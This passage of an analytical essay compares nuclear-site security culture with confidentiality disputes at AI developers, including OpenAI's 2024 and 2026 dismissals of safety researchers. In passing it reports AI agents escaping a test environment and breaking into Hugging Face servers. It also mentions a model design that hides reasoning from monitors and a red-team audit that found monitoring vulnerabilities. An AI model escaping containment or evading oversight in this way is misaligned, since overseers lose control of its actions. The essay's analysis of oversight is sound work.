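These beliefs are closer to agreement than to legitimacy. Someone who takes the threat of theft seriously may still think that the site has no right to search their car. But some of the IAEA's signs of a healthy culture resemble procedural justice. For example, managers ask for feedback and revise procedures in response, and staff do not find the procedures an excessive burden. In one of the IAEA's worked examples, staff disagree about whether their organisation values security. One possible cause is that senior people and important visitors skip the time-consuming checks, which would break Leventhal's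 consistency rule.

### Whether anyone can measure it

The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* (2017) sets out a six-stage method. An organisation forms a team from several departments, plans the work, gathers evidence, analyses it, grades the results green, yellow or red, and agrees on an action plan. The evidence comes from an anonymous survey, interviews, documents such as incident reports, and observation of people at work. The IAEA recommends combining these sources because each has weaknesses; for example, people behave differently when someone is watching. It also wants participation to be voluntary, which encourages honest answers but may leave out the staff who care least.

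Indonesia's nuclear agency tried the method at three research facilities in 2015. *Conducting Nuclear Security Culture Self-Assessments in Nuclear Research Facilities* (Antariksawan, Khairul and colleagues, 2018) reports that 277 people, about half the staff, rated 30 statements on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.25, just above the green zone's threshold of 5. The team had validated the questions by checking that 25 people found them easy to understand, which was sensible but doesn't show that sites with higher scores are harder to steal from.

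Comparing security-culture scores with later thefts would be a better test, but there are too few thefts. Safety culture is easier to test because every plant has minor mishaps. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) analysed 2,876 survey responses from 63 American nuclear power sites. Sites with better safety-culture scores tended to have fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in the same year (a correlation of −0.37) and in the next (−0.27). The scores therefore account statistically for about 14% and 7% of the differences in shutdowns between sites. They were significantly related to six of 11 performance measures in the first year and seven in the second. The second year's results are more convincing, because staff may rate their plant's culture lower when it has just had a bad year.

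Questions about personal responsibility were among the least useful. Staff answers averaged 6.54 out of 7 and were unrelated to most of the performance measures. When almost everyone says that raising safety concerns is their responsibility, the answers can't distinguish good sites from bad ones. Staff's views of their managers' commitment were more informative.

Britain's nuclear regulator has gone further in testing a measure of safety culture. Shaw (2023), in *Development of a safety culture model and measure*, acknowledges that some earlier measures lack strong validity. One study Shaw cites tested the IAEA's five-part model of safety culture, partly on 468 workers at a Spanish nuclear plant, and found that a single overall score fitted the answers better than five separate scores. Researchers collected 3,480 responses from 15 organisations for the new British measure. Organisations that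 inspectors rated as high performers scored better on all six of the measure's dimensions than those rated low, although an organisation's reputation might have influenced both staff and inspectors.

There appears to be no comparable test of the IAEA's security survey. An AI company could use the survey to find out what annoys its staff, but a good score would not be evidence that the company's model weights are safe.

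### Trusted staff

Insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, according to Bunn and Sagan. Their guide draws ten lessons from failures at nuclear sites, banks, armies and elsewhere, and the first two are warnings against trusting staff just because they seem loyal or have passed a background check.

Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at the Luch nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Inflation had wiped out the value of his pay, and he later said he wanted money for a refrigerator and a stove. Smirnov knew that the plant wrote off about 3% of its uranium as unavoidable waste. He worked more carefully than the rules assumed, wasted less and took the difference home in small amounts over several months. At a 3% allowance, the plant had to process only 50 kilograms for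 1.5 kilograms to vanish without anyone noticing a shortfall:

50 × 0.03 = 1.5

Police caught Smirnov by chance while arresting acquaintances of his for another theft. A background check would probably have found nothing, because he had no criminal plan when he was hired. Decent pay might have stopped him. A tighter waste allowance might have stopped him too, and it would also have worked on a thief with no money troubles.

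The sabotage of the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium is harder to learn from, because investigators have never publicly identified the culprit. In August 2014 someone opened a valve and drained about 65,000 litres of oil from the steam turbine, which overheated. The reactor shut down automatically and stayed offline for more than four months. The damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, but repairs and lost production cost well over €100 million. Investigators concluded it was deliberate and suspected an insider.

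It later emerged that a contractor who had passed Doel's security checks had left in 2012 to fight in Syria, although nothing connects him to the sabotage. The culprit may have had a grievance, served a cause or been paid. Because the motive is unknown, nobody can say whether fairer treatment would have helped. The operator's response was mostly technical. It added cameras and required people to enter some areas in pairs.

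Requiring people to work in pairs has limits too. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers cooperated. According to Bunn and Sagan, the gang held both managers' families hostage. Even a rule that stopped every lone insider would not have prevented the roughly 10% of crimes in one insider-crime database that involved several insiders acting together. In the same database, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

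### Rules that nobody follows

Bunn and Sagan also warn managers not to assume that staff follow security rules. They describe nuclear guards who slept on duty, and others who patrolled with unloaded guns, apparently because shift managers feared accidental shots. Ordinary incentives are often the cause, since security procedures take time away from work that might earn a promotion.

Bunn and Sagan argue that employees typically ignore rules they think are senseless, and then begin to follow the others only when convenient. They quote a security specialist's estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are useless or harmful. The figure is a guess, but the argument is one of the better ones for making sure employees see rules as legitimate, because it implies that a bad rule both wastes time and weakens compliance with other rules.

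The guide is weaker evidence on how much culture matters, because it collects only failures. A former American general in charge of nuclear security told Bunn that good security is "20 percent equipment and 80 percent culture". This is almost the same as the claim about legitimacy, but nobody has measured those percentages. Bunn and Sagan say it is unknown how much disgruntlement raises the chance that an insider will steal nuclear material.

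### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project in the Second World War, insisted on strict compartmentation. Many of the scientists thought it would slow the work, because one group often had the solution to another group's problem. Edward Condon, the associate director of the Los Alamos laboratory, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks and gave the security policy as his main reason. Leo Szilard, a physicist in the project's Chicago laboratory, later blamed compartmentation for delaying the bomb.

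Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, won a compromise that let scientists there discuss one another's work, including at a weekly meeting, while the army censored their mail and restricted their travel. The physicist Richard Feynman told a story about the effect of such openness on a group of young soldiers he supervised, who at first ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on, and they finished nine in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. They also began to invent better methods and to work at night without supervision.

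Feynman may have embellished the story, and practice and better methods would have sped up the work anyway. The story is also about how hard people worked, not how well they kept secrets. Still, it suggests that people work harder under a restriction when they know what it protects. Security officers were less willing to learn from Feynman's pranks. He exposed security weaknesses by cracking safes at the project's sites, and Bunn and Sagan note that he was barred from certain facilities as a result.

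The compromise also had a cost. The atomic spies Hall and Fuchs both worked at Los Alamos, where scientists could talk most freely.

### The disks that never existed

In July 2004 staff at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, could not find two computer disks that were listed as holding secret data. The director, Peter Nanos, stopped nearly all work at the laboratory, which had about 12,000 workers. A laser had injured a student's eye that month, and Nanos blamed both on a culture of "cowboys" who ignored the rules. He suspended more than 20 people and dismissed several. Some work did not resume until early 2005.

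In January 2005 the Department of Energy announced that the disks had never existed. Staff had entered barcodes for them in the inventory but had never attached the barcodes to any disks. The laboratory put the cost of the shutdown at about $119 million, and the government's estimate was as high as $370 million. That is about $10,000 to $31,000 for each of the 12,000 workers.

Nanos had some reason for alarm, because two hard drives containing weapons data had gone missing at Los Alamos in 2000 and turned up behind a photocopier. But the shutdown was based on a faulty list, and it punished thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Employees attacked Nanos on a blog that a colleague had set up, some retired early, and Nanos left in May 2005. Lapses also continued after the shutdown. In 2006, police on a drug raid found classified Los Alamos documents in the home of a contractor's former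 employee.

It is hard to say how much the shutdown harmed security. Anger on a blog doesn't show that security suffered, and nobody seems to have measured whether staff became less willing to report problems. But they had a new reason to hesitate, because anyone who later found a gap in an inventory knew that reporting it might close the laboratory.

### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the US Air Force revealed that officers who controlled nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests, mainly by texting one another the answers. By the end of the month it had implicated 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers. The officers had been carefully vetted and worked under very tight controls.

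The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100%. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said that they had cheated to get perfect scores, not to pass. Some simple arithmetic shows why this standard was unreasonable. Suppose that each of the three monthly tests has 30 questions and that a good officer answers 98% of questions correctly:

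- chance of passing one test, with at least 27 correct answers: 99.7%
- chance of a perfect score on all three: 0.98^90 ≈ 16%

A good officer would almost always pass but would get three perfect scores only about one month in six. Officers could easily conclude that the tests measured ambition rather than competence, and that sharing answers harmed no one. That excuse is a neutralisation, and the commanders had made it plausible. The Air Force removed nine commanders and made the tests pass-or-fail, which took away most of the reason to cheat.

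The officers may still have accepted the Air Force's right to command them, and no evidence emerged that they were careless with the missiles themselves. Malmstrom shows that people can lose respect for a rule while remaining loyal to the institution behind it.

### Alarms at Y-12

In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They got through four layers of fences and set off several alarms. Then they hammered on the wall of the uranium building and poured blood on it before anyone came to look.

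According to Bunn and Sagan, the guards were so slow because a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras they needed to check alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering but assumed it was construction work, although it was not yet dawn.

Y-12's security contractor had earlier received "outstanding" scores for its mock battles and $2.2 million in bonuses. But in 2004, federal inspectors found that managers had been telling guards the mock attackers' plans up to three weeks in advance.

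Legitimacy explains only part of how the guards responded to the alarms. As the IAEA's model suggests, they might have taken each alarm more seriously if they had believed more firmly in the threat. But the cameras would still have been broken, and a guard who ran to every alarm would soon have been exhausted. Fixing the equipment would have helped more, because the alarms would then have been worth responding to.

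### How far the comparison carries over to AI companies

Nuclear sites differ from AI developers in ways that make security rules easier to defend:

| | Nuclear sites | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside authority | A regulator licenses and inspects them | They have some legal duties but need no licence to hold model weights |
| Staff | Often need a government clearance | Mostly vetted by the employer, and often move between rivals |
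| What they protect | Largely material that someone can weigh | Files and ideas that a thief can copy without removing |
| Threat | The state defines what a site must withstand | Each company decides, and its staff may disagree |
| Secrets | Mostly connected with weapons or site security | Dangerous secrets mixed with commercial ones |
| Research habits | Secrecy from the start of a career | A tradition of publishing and sharing |

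The main obstacle to applying the IAEA's approach at AI companies is the lack of an agreed threat. A nuclear site can tell its staff that stolen material could be used to make a bomb, and hardly anyone will disagree. An AI company can make a similar case for protecting the weights of a model that is good at hacking, but not for protecting a training technique that mainly saves money. If it tries, staff may start to doubt what it says about the weights as well. A regulator could make a rule more credible by confirming that it protects the public, but most AI companies have to vouch for their own rules.

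Physical accounting doesn't transfer well to AI companies, because someone can copy model weights without removing anything. It also helps nuclear sites less than it seems to. A real theft at Podolsk didn't show up in the accounts, while the accounts at Los Alamos indicated a theft that hadn't happened. AI companies that rely on access logs could make both mistakes. They should check that a record is right before suspending anyone because of it.

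The warning about trusted staff applies with more force to AI companies, which typically know less about the people they hire. So does the lesson of Y-12. Suppose an AI company logs 100,000 staff actions a day and its software wrongly flags one in a hundred. Checking those 1,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take 83 hours, more than ten people's working day. Three reviewers would soon learn to dismiss most alerts unread. A plan like Anthropic's "eyes on everything" therefore depends on a low rate of false alarms as well as wide coverage, apart from any resentment the monitoring causes.

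Malmstrom's lesson also applies readily to AI developers. A company that demands a 100% pass rate in security training, or rewards managers for reporting no incidents, will probably get those results whether or not its security is good.

The Manhattan Project is the closest match for protecting research secrets at an AI company, because its scientists also needed one another's ideas. Oppenheimer's compromise, which could appeal to such a company, was to let researchers talk freely to colleagues but say nothing to outsiders. Los Alamos had the added protection of an isolated site, and the army read its scientists' letters. AI researchers live in cities where their friends, partners and former colleagues work for rivals, and their employers have no equivalent of mail censorship. A company that adopted Oppenheimer's compromise would therefore rely far more on its researchers' discretion than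 General Groves, the project's director, did. Even his precautions did not stop Theodore Hall and Klaus Fuchs from passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

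## Disputes over confidentiality at AI developers

At Los Alamos, scientists could talk freely to colleagues but not to outsiders. That compromise is awkward for AI safety researchers, because talking to outsiders is often part of their job. They answer auditors' questions, compare notes with people at rival companies and ask independent experts to check their work. A security team can regard the same conversations as leaks. OpenAI has had several public disputes over confidentiality, and the two sides have usually disagreed about both what happened and who was right.

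### The 2024 disputes at OpenAI

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose team worked on keeping future AI systems under control, and Pavel Izmailov. They cited one person with knowledge of the situation. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK said it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

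Aschenbrenner told his side in a podcast interview that June, which the blogger thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or research secrets. After a serious security incident he shared the memo with board members, and the company reprimanded him for it. The alleged leak involved a different document. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes it as a brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers. He called it benign and said such sharing was normal at OpenAI. He also said the company had told him the security memo was a reason he was fired rather than warned again.

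OpenAI maintained that he had leaked information. A spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She also said the company disagreed with his description of its security.

No public document establishes which account is right. By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI punished him for raising a security concern with its board, a clearly internal channel. By OpenAI's account, he gave outsiders an internal planning document without permission, which many employers would treat as a breach even if its author thought it harmless. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can have a valid ground for dismissing an employee it already wanted to dismiss for another reason.

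In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left, refused, though he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

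Departing employees may receive confidentiality and non-disparagement terms together, but the two restrict different things. A confidentiality rule stops an engineer from describing a training method, while a non-disparagement clause stops them from saying that the company is careless, even if every fact they mention is already public. Because a non-disparagement clause protects no secret, staff who fully accept the need for secrecy can still think the company has no right to impose such a clause.

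In June 2024, current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". It had thirteen signatories, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not retaliate against people who made risk-related secrets public after other channels had failed.

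The letter's signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets and that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Platformer complained that they offered few details of the recklessness they alleged. The complaint was fair, but they could hardly have given those details without risking a breach of the confidentiality agreements they were objecting to.

Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is one former employee's impression, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

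### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three employees who worked on safety. The company said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

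Two of the three had worked on an investigation that was embarrassing for OpenAI. In July, the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, and Balesni was also involved. METR published its report in late August. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company "may have limited an independent audit of the incident".

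On September 1 the technology news site The Information had published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. The design was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning steps less visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and set out to trace its source, according to Free Press Journal's summary of a later Wall Street Journal report. One of OpenAI's engineers was also under arrest for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, which gave the company another reason to be nervous. Nothing connects the three researchers to that case.

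#### The letter of October 8

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking the Astra story and say they do not know who did. They also say they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree to limits on designs that nobody can monitor. The three had long worked on this subject, and in 2025 they co-authored a paper arguing that developers can detect some risks by reading a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering.

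The reasons they describe for their dismissals differ:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was because of the way he had communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes his reply: "Talking to METR was my job." He said the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.
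- **Wang** said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and IT had failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** said he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Free Press Journal also quotes him as saying that the reason was "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations". It is unclear whether those words were OpenAI's or his own.

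According to the letter, Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep AI models monitorable, with the knowledge of board members and senior executives. He had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. The letter mentions a rumour that the three had shared a board-level memo. They say nobody at OpenAI raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

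#### OpenAI's reply and later reports

The next day OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied retaliation, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

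The Wall Street Journal reported more details on October 22, which EconoTimes relayed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI's security staff had asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Free Press Journal adds that the company suspected the three of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs, which they deny.

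EconoTimes also reported that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would share more in the coming weeks. One of the researchers' main fears was that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to limit auditors' access. In September, Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

#### How both accounts could be partly true

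OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the letter says that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. The two statements may refer to different policies. A company can have a clear rule about which messaging apps staff may use but no settled rule about what an auditor may know. Someone could then follow the audit team's habits and still break a written rule.

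Korbak's reply also does not show that he communicated with METR in a permitted way. His job required him to communicate with METR, but he says OpenAI objected to how he did it. If OpenAI never told him which way was permitted, however, he could not have known. Resolving this would require the policy as it stood in August and the messages, neither of which is public.

By Wang's account, the incident was as much a technical failure as a human one, because promptly removing her access would have prevented it. If she was dismissed only for a mistake that she reported within minutes, other staff have learned not to report such mistakes. But OpenAI's reference to a pattern of violations suggests that it thinks there were other grounds for her dismissal.

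Its refusal to give details is poor evidence for either side. Suppose that an employer who had found a real breach would withhold the details eight times in ten, to protect the secret and avoid being sued, and that one who was retaliating would withhold them nine times in ten. For an employee who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely, the chance of retaliation becomes:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

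The employee's estimate has barely moved from 50%. People at OpenAI who trusted the company in September could therefore reasonably keep trusting it, and those who didn't could feel their doubts were confirmed.

### The dismissals under Leventhal's rules

Leventhal's six rules for fair procedures give a way to sort what is known about the dismissals from what isn't.

| Rule | What is public | What is unknown |
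|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The researchers say their conduct was normal a month earlier | Whether OpenAI treated other staff who messaged outsiders the same way |
| Bias suppression | OpenAI investigated people who had helped outsiders to examine OpenAI | Who made the decision, and whether anyone independent reviewed it |
| Accuracy | Security staff looked at Signal chats; the researchers dispute the findings | What the chats contained, and what other evidence there was |
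| Correctability | The researchers say nobody put the memo allegation to them | Whether they could appeal, and whether the oversight bodies acted on their letter |
| Representativeness | The letter says policies for the investigation were still developing | Whether safety researchers had a say in them |
| Ethicality | Security staff asked to see personal phones | Whether the researchers could refuse, and how much of their private lives the search exposed |

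None of this establishes that OpenAI broke any of the rules. On correctability, for instance, the company may never have relied on the alleged memo, in which case it had no need to ask about it. If it did rely on the memo, it could rebut the complaint by saying when it gave the three a chance to respond.

The phone search is hard to judge. It included private messages, but it targeted particular people suspected of a leak, which is much narrower than monitoring everyone. OpenAI also could not tell from its own logs what they had said on Signal. The disappearing messages removed evidence that might have proved a breach or cleared the researchers.

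Explanation is the part of fairness that OpenAI could have improved most easily. It may have had good reasons not to publish the details, including the researchers' privacy and the secrets at issue, but those reasons apply much less strongly to telling each person in writing which rule they had broken. Korbak says he received no such explanation.

Hensel and Kacprzak found that employees who merely saw colleagues punished also changed their behaviour, so OpenAI's remaining staff may well have become more careful with secrets. Wang thinks they also learned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If she is right, staff have also become somewhat less candid, and the company's auditors may be the first to notice.

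### A resignation without a leak

An employee who objects to what a company is doing can also resign and say so. Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and publicly warned about AI. Such a warning need not break any confidentiality rule, because a former employee can say that a company is moving too fast, or that its safety work is falling behind, using only their own judgement and facts the company has already published.

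This route avoids most of the argument about OpenAI's three researchers, because nobody has to decide whether a document was sensitive or an app was approved. But under the terms that OpenAI withdrew in 2024, a departing employee who gave a warning like this could have risked losing their shares without revealing any secrets. This illustrates why non-disparagement terms are hard to defend as a security measure.

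This approach has the same weakness that Platformer found in the "Right to Warn" letter. Without details, listeners have to trust the person giving the warning, and the company can reply that it takes safety seriously and say no more. The researcher also gives up the access that made their opinion worth hearing, and after a year may know little more about the company's models than a well-read outsider.

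### Letting an outsider see the evidence

Staff who stay can also come to doubt a confidentiality rule without becoming disloyal. For example, an engineer who decides that the company's strongest unreleased model is dangerous has more reason to protect the weights from theft but less reason to keep quiet about the danger, though one rule may cover both.

An independent evaluator could ease that conflict. A company might let one examine its internal evidence and publish a conclusion, but insist on removing some pages because they might help rivals. That reason could well be sincere, since evidence about how a model behaves may also reveal how the company built it. But a company that mainly wanted to hide a failure would give the same reason.

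Readers couldn't tell those motives apart. They would still be better off than people trying to judge OpenAI's dismissals, because someone outside the company would have seen the evidence and could disclose that something was missing. The worried engineer would also have less reason to leak the missing pages. Both benefits depend on the evaluator being willing to publish unwelcome findings and on the company giving it enough access, which Senator Blumenthal's office questioned in the case of the Hugging Face audit.

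*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes more broadly that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face could give its own account as the victim of a break-in, and The Information published details of Astra's design that OpenAI apparently wanted to keep secret. But it is close to true of the detailed evidence, which outsiders mostly see only when a company gives them access.

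### One rule for very different secrets

An ordinary confidentiality agreement covers everything an employee learns at work that the company has not published. At an AI developer, this puts things together that staff may judge very differently:

| Information | Who suffers if it gets out | Who suffers if it stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The company, and the public if the model is dangerous | Hardly anyone |
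| A method that bypasses safeguards | The public | Hardly anyone, if the company fixes the weakness |
| A cheaper training method | The company | Mainly rivals |
| A failed safety test | Mainly the company | The public, and perhaps customers |

Staff can regard the rule as plainly right for the first two rows, as ordinary business for the third and as suspect for the fourth. If they think the company uses it to hide failures, they may come to doubt it in the other rows too. Bunn and Sagan saw something similar at nuclear sites, where a senseless rule weakened compliance with sensible ones. The mechanism isn't specific to nuclear sites, though nobody has shown that it occurs at AI companies.

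A broad rule also makes punishment hard to interpret. Suppose that forty people at a company have discussed safety work with outsiders on an unapproved app, and the company dismisses three of them. Since all forty broke the rule, the breach doesn't explain why the company chose those three. Perhaps they shared the most sensitive material, or perhaps managers disliked them most. Colleagues who know about the other thirty-seven will guess at the reason, and the company can't correct them without revealing what it found. This problem arises less often when a rule forbids fewer harmless acts.

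One remedy is to write separate rules for separate kinds of information, as the "Right to Warn" signatories in effect proposed when they distinguished trade secrets from risks. This works for the weights file, which doesn't reveal whether the company is behaving well. It works less well for what employees know, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk.

Astra's design, for example, is a research secret because a rival could learn from it how to improve performance. The design may also make the model harder to monitor, which makes it safety information of the kind that people outside the company have a claim to know. An engineer who consults a list of categories would find the design under both, with opposite instructions.

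Researchers can sometimes disclose part of a fact and withhold the rest. For example, a researcher could tell an auditor that a new design makes a model's reasoning less visible without explaining how the design works. Balesni says he did roughly this when he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. But researchers can easily misjudge how much is safe to share, since an expert may be able to reconstruct a design from a fairly general description. The people best placed to judge how much a description reveals often work on the security team or at a rival laboratory and are not part of the conversation.

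A vulnerability is much less dangerous to publish once it has been repaired. In the summer of 2026, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR reported vulnerabilities in the version it had examined. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI told METR that it had patched those affecting the system in use, but METR said it had not evaluated that claim. A rule that kept such findings secret only until they were repaired would be easier to defend to staff than one with no end date. Some laws also protect certain reports whatever a company's rules say, but researchers still have to decide what to include in a message to an auditor.

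### The missing data

No public data shows how staff at any leading AI developer rate their employer's security rules. Outsiders know what three dismissed researchers think and what thirteen people signed in 2024. The letter of October 8 mentions a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which 394 OpenAI employees signed, but someone can want AI development to slow down and still think the rules on secrets are fair.

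Other gaps in the evidence prevent a direct test of the claim about legitimacy at these companies. None of them appears to publish how many employees it disciplines for mishandling information, how many raise safety concerns internally, or how often those concerns change a decision. There is also no count of leaks before and after the October dismissals. Even with such figures, a fall in internal reports could mean that problems had become rarer or that people had become afraid to report them.

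Asking staff would not take many of them. A random sample of 400 people would usually put the share who accept a given rule within about five percentage points of the true figure:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.049

A survey of employees would need separate questions about weights, research secrets and safety failures. An outside body would also have to collect the answers, because employees who have just watched security staff ask for colleagues' phones may not believe their employer's promise of anonymity.

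## How security rules can be made acceptable to staff, and what that costs

A company that found its staff thought the secrecy rules unfair would still have to decide what to change. The fourth premise of the claim about legitimacy is that fair procedures can make rules seem legitimate to staff at an acceptable cost. Most of the obvious ways to do this are already in use somewhere, but hardly anyone has measured their effect on security.

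### CERT's positive incentives

The best-known attempt to find out comes from CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University. Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016), in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, accept that companies need monitoring and sanctions, but want to add three things:

- **Job engagement**: employees find their work absorbing.
- **Organisational support**: employees believe that the organisation values them, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly.
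- **Connection with colleagues**: employees trust the people they work with and feel close to them.

Moore and colleagues first rated three past incidents involving disgruntled insiders. Perceived support was negative in all three incidents, engagement was negative in two, and connection with colleagues was negative in only one. Three cases are very weak evidence, but they suggest that friendly teams are a poor safeguard. Close colleagues may also be slower to suspect one another, so a company that builds trust with its staff still needs logs and a two-person rule.

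The researchers then surveyed members of an information-sharing group for people who run insider-threat programmes. They received 23 usable replies, each from a different organisation. Respondents estimated how often cyber theft and sabotage happened at their organisation, and how supported and fairly treated its employees felt. Where support was one point higher on a five-point scale, misbehaviour was about one point lower (a slope of −1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.71 to −0.41). The slope for fairness was −0.35 (−0.78 to −0.12).

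Both results are statistically significant, but the survey is weak evidence. Only about five of the 23 respondents answered every question, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Each respondent supplied both ratings, as in most surveys of rule-following, but here they also had to guess how thousands of colleagues felt. Moore and colleagues say the results can't be generalised to other organisations.

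Their computer simulation adds less than it seems to. It represents an organisation of about 1,000 people, around 150 of whom are disgruntled at any time, and each year 0.2% of those attack:

150 × 0.002 × 20 years = 6 incidents

In this model, the number of incidents falls by half when employees become dissatisfied half as fast and recover 50% faster. But the model assumes that only disgruntled employees attack, so reducing disgruntlement was bound to reduce attacks. It does not include planted agents.

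Later work has not filled the gap. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* describes a 2021 follow-up survey of the same group, in which practitioners worried that relying too much on controls would damage trust, productivity and staff retention. This is informed opinion rather than incident data, and no controlled trial of the approach appears to exist. A separate study, *Autonomous Motivation and Information Security Policy Compliance*, found that job satisfaction was linked to a sense of personal responsibility, which was in turn linked to following security rules. The link between satisfaction and responsibility was weaker where punishment was more severe, and the study recommends keeping deterrence moderate.

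Most of CERT's recommendations are ordinary good management, such as fair pay, clear expectations and decent supervisors. An AI company has reasons to do these things anyway, since replacing a good engineer is expensive, so it can reasonably adopt them on weak evidence. It needs stronger evidence to justify measures that slow down security decisions.

### Writing the rules

Staff who help draft a rule can point out where it would stop them from working, and may feel more bound by it. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a target for a task. Students who could give their opinion before the target was set thought the procedure fairest. Those who could speak only after the decision was final still thought it fairer than those who had no say. German law goes further than consultation by giving works councils a right of co-decision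 over technology that monitors employees.

The experiment also shows how a company could abuse consultation by asking for views it does not intend to use. That might work once, but engineers will notice if no draft ever changes. Genuine consultation takes a few weeks, which is acceptable for a policy on document labels but too long in an emergency.

Stating the reason for a rule helps staff tell whether it protects the public or the company. A 2003 meta-analysis by John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt found that people retaliate less when they get an adequate explanation. Greenberg similarly found that theft rose less at the plant where managers explained the pay cut. American officials who classify a document must state on it which category of reason applies.

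Giving staff the reason for a rule can reveal the secret it protects. A spy who reads that a model's results are restricted "because of biological risks" learns which results to look for. Sometimes a partial explanation is enough. Since 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, has publicly named the affected product within about a week of reporting a new flaw to the product's maker, but it withholds the technical details.

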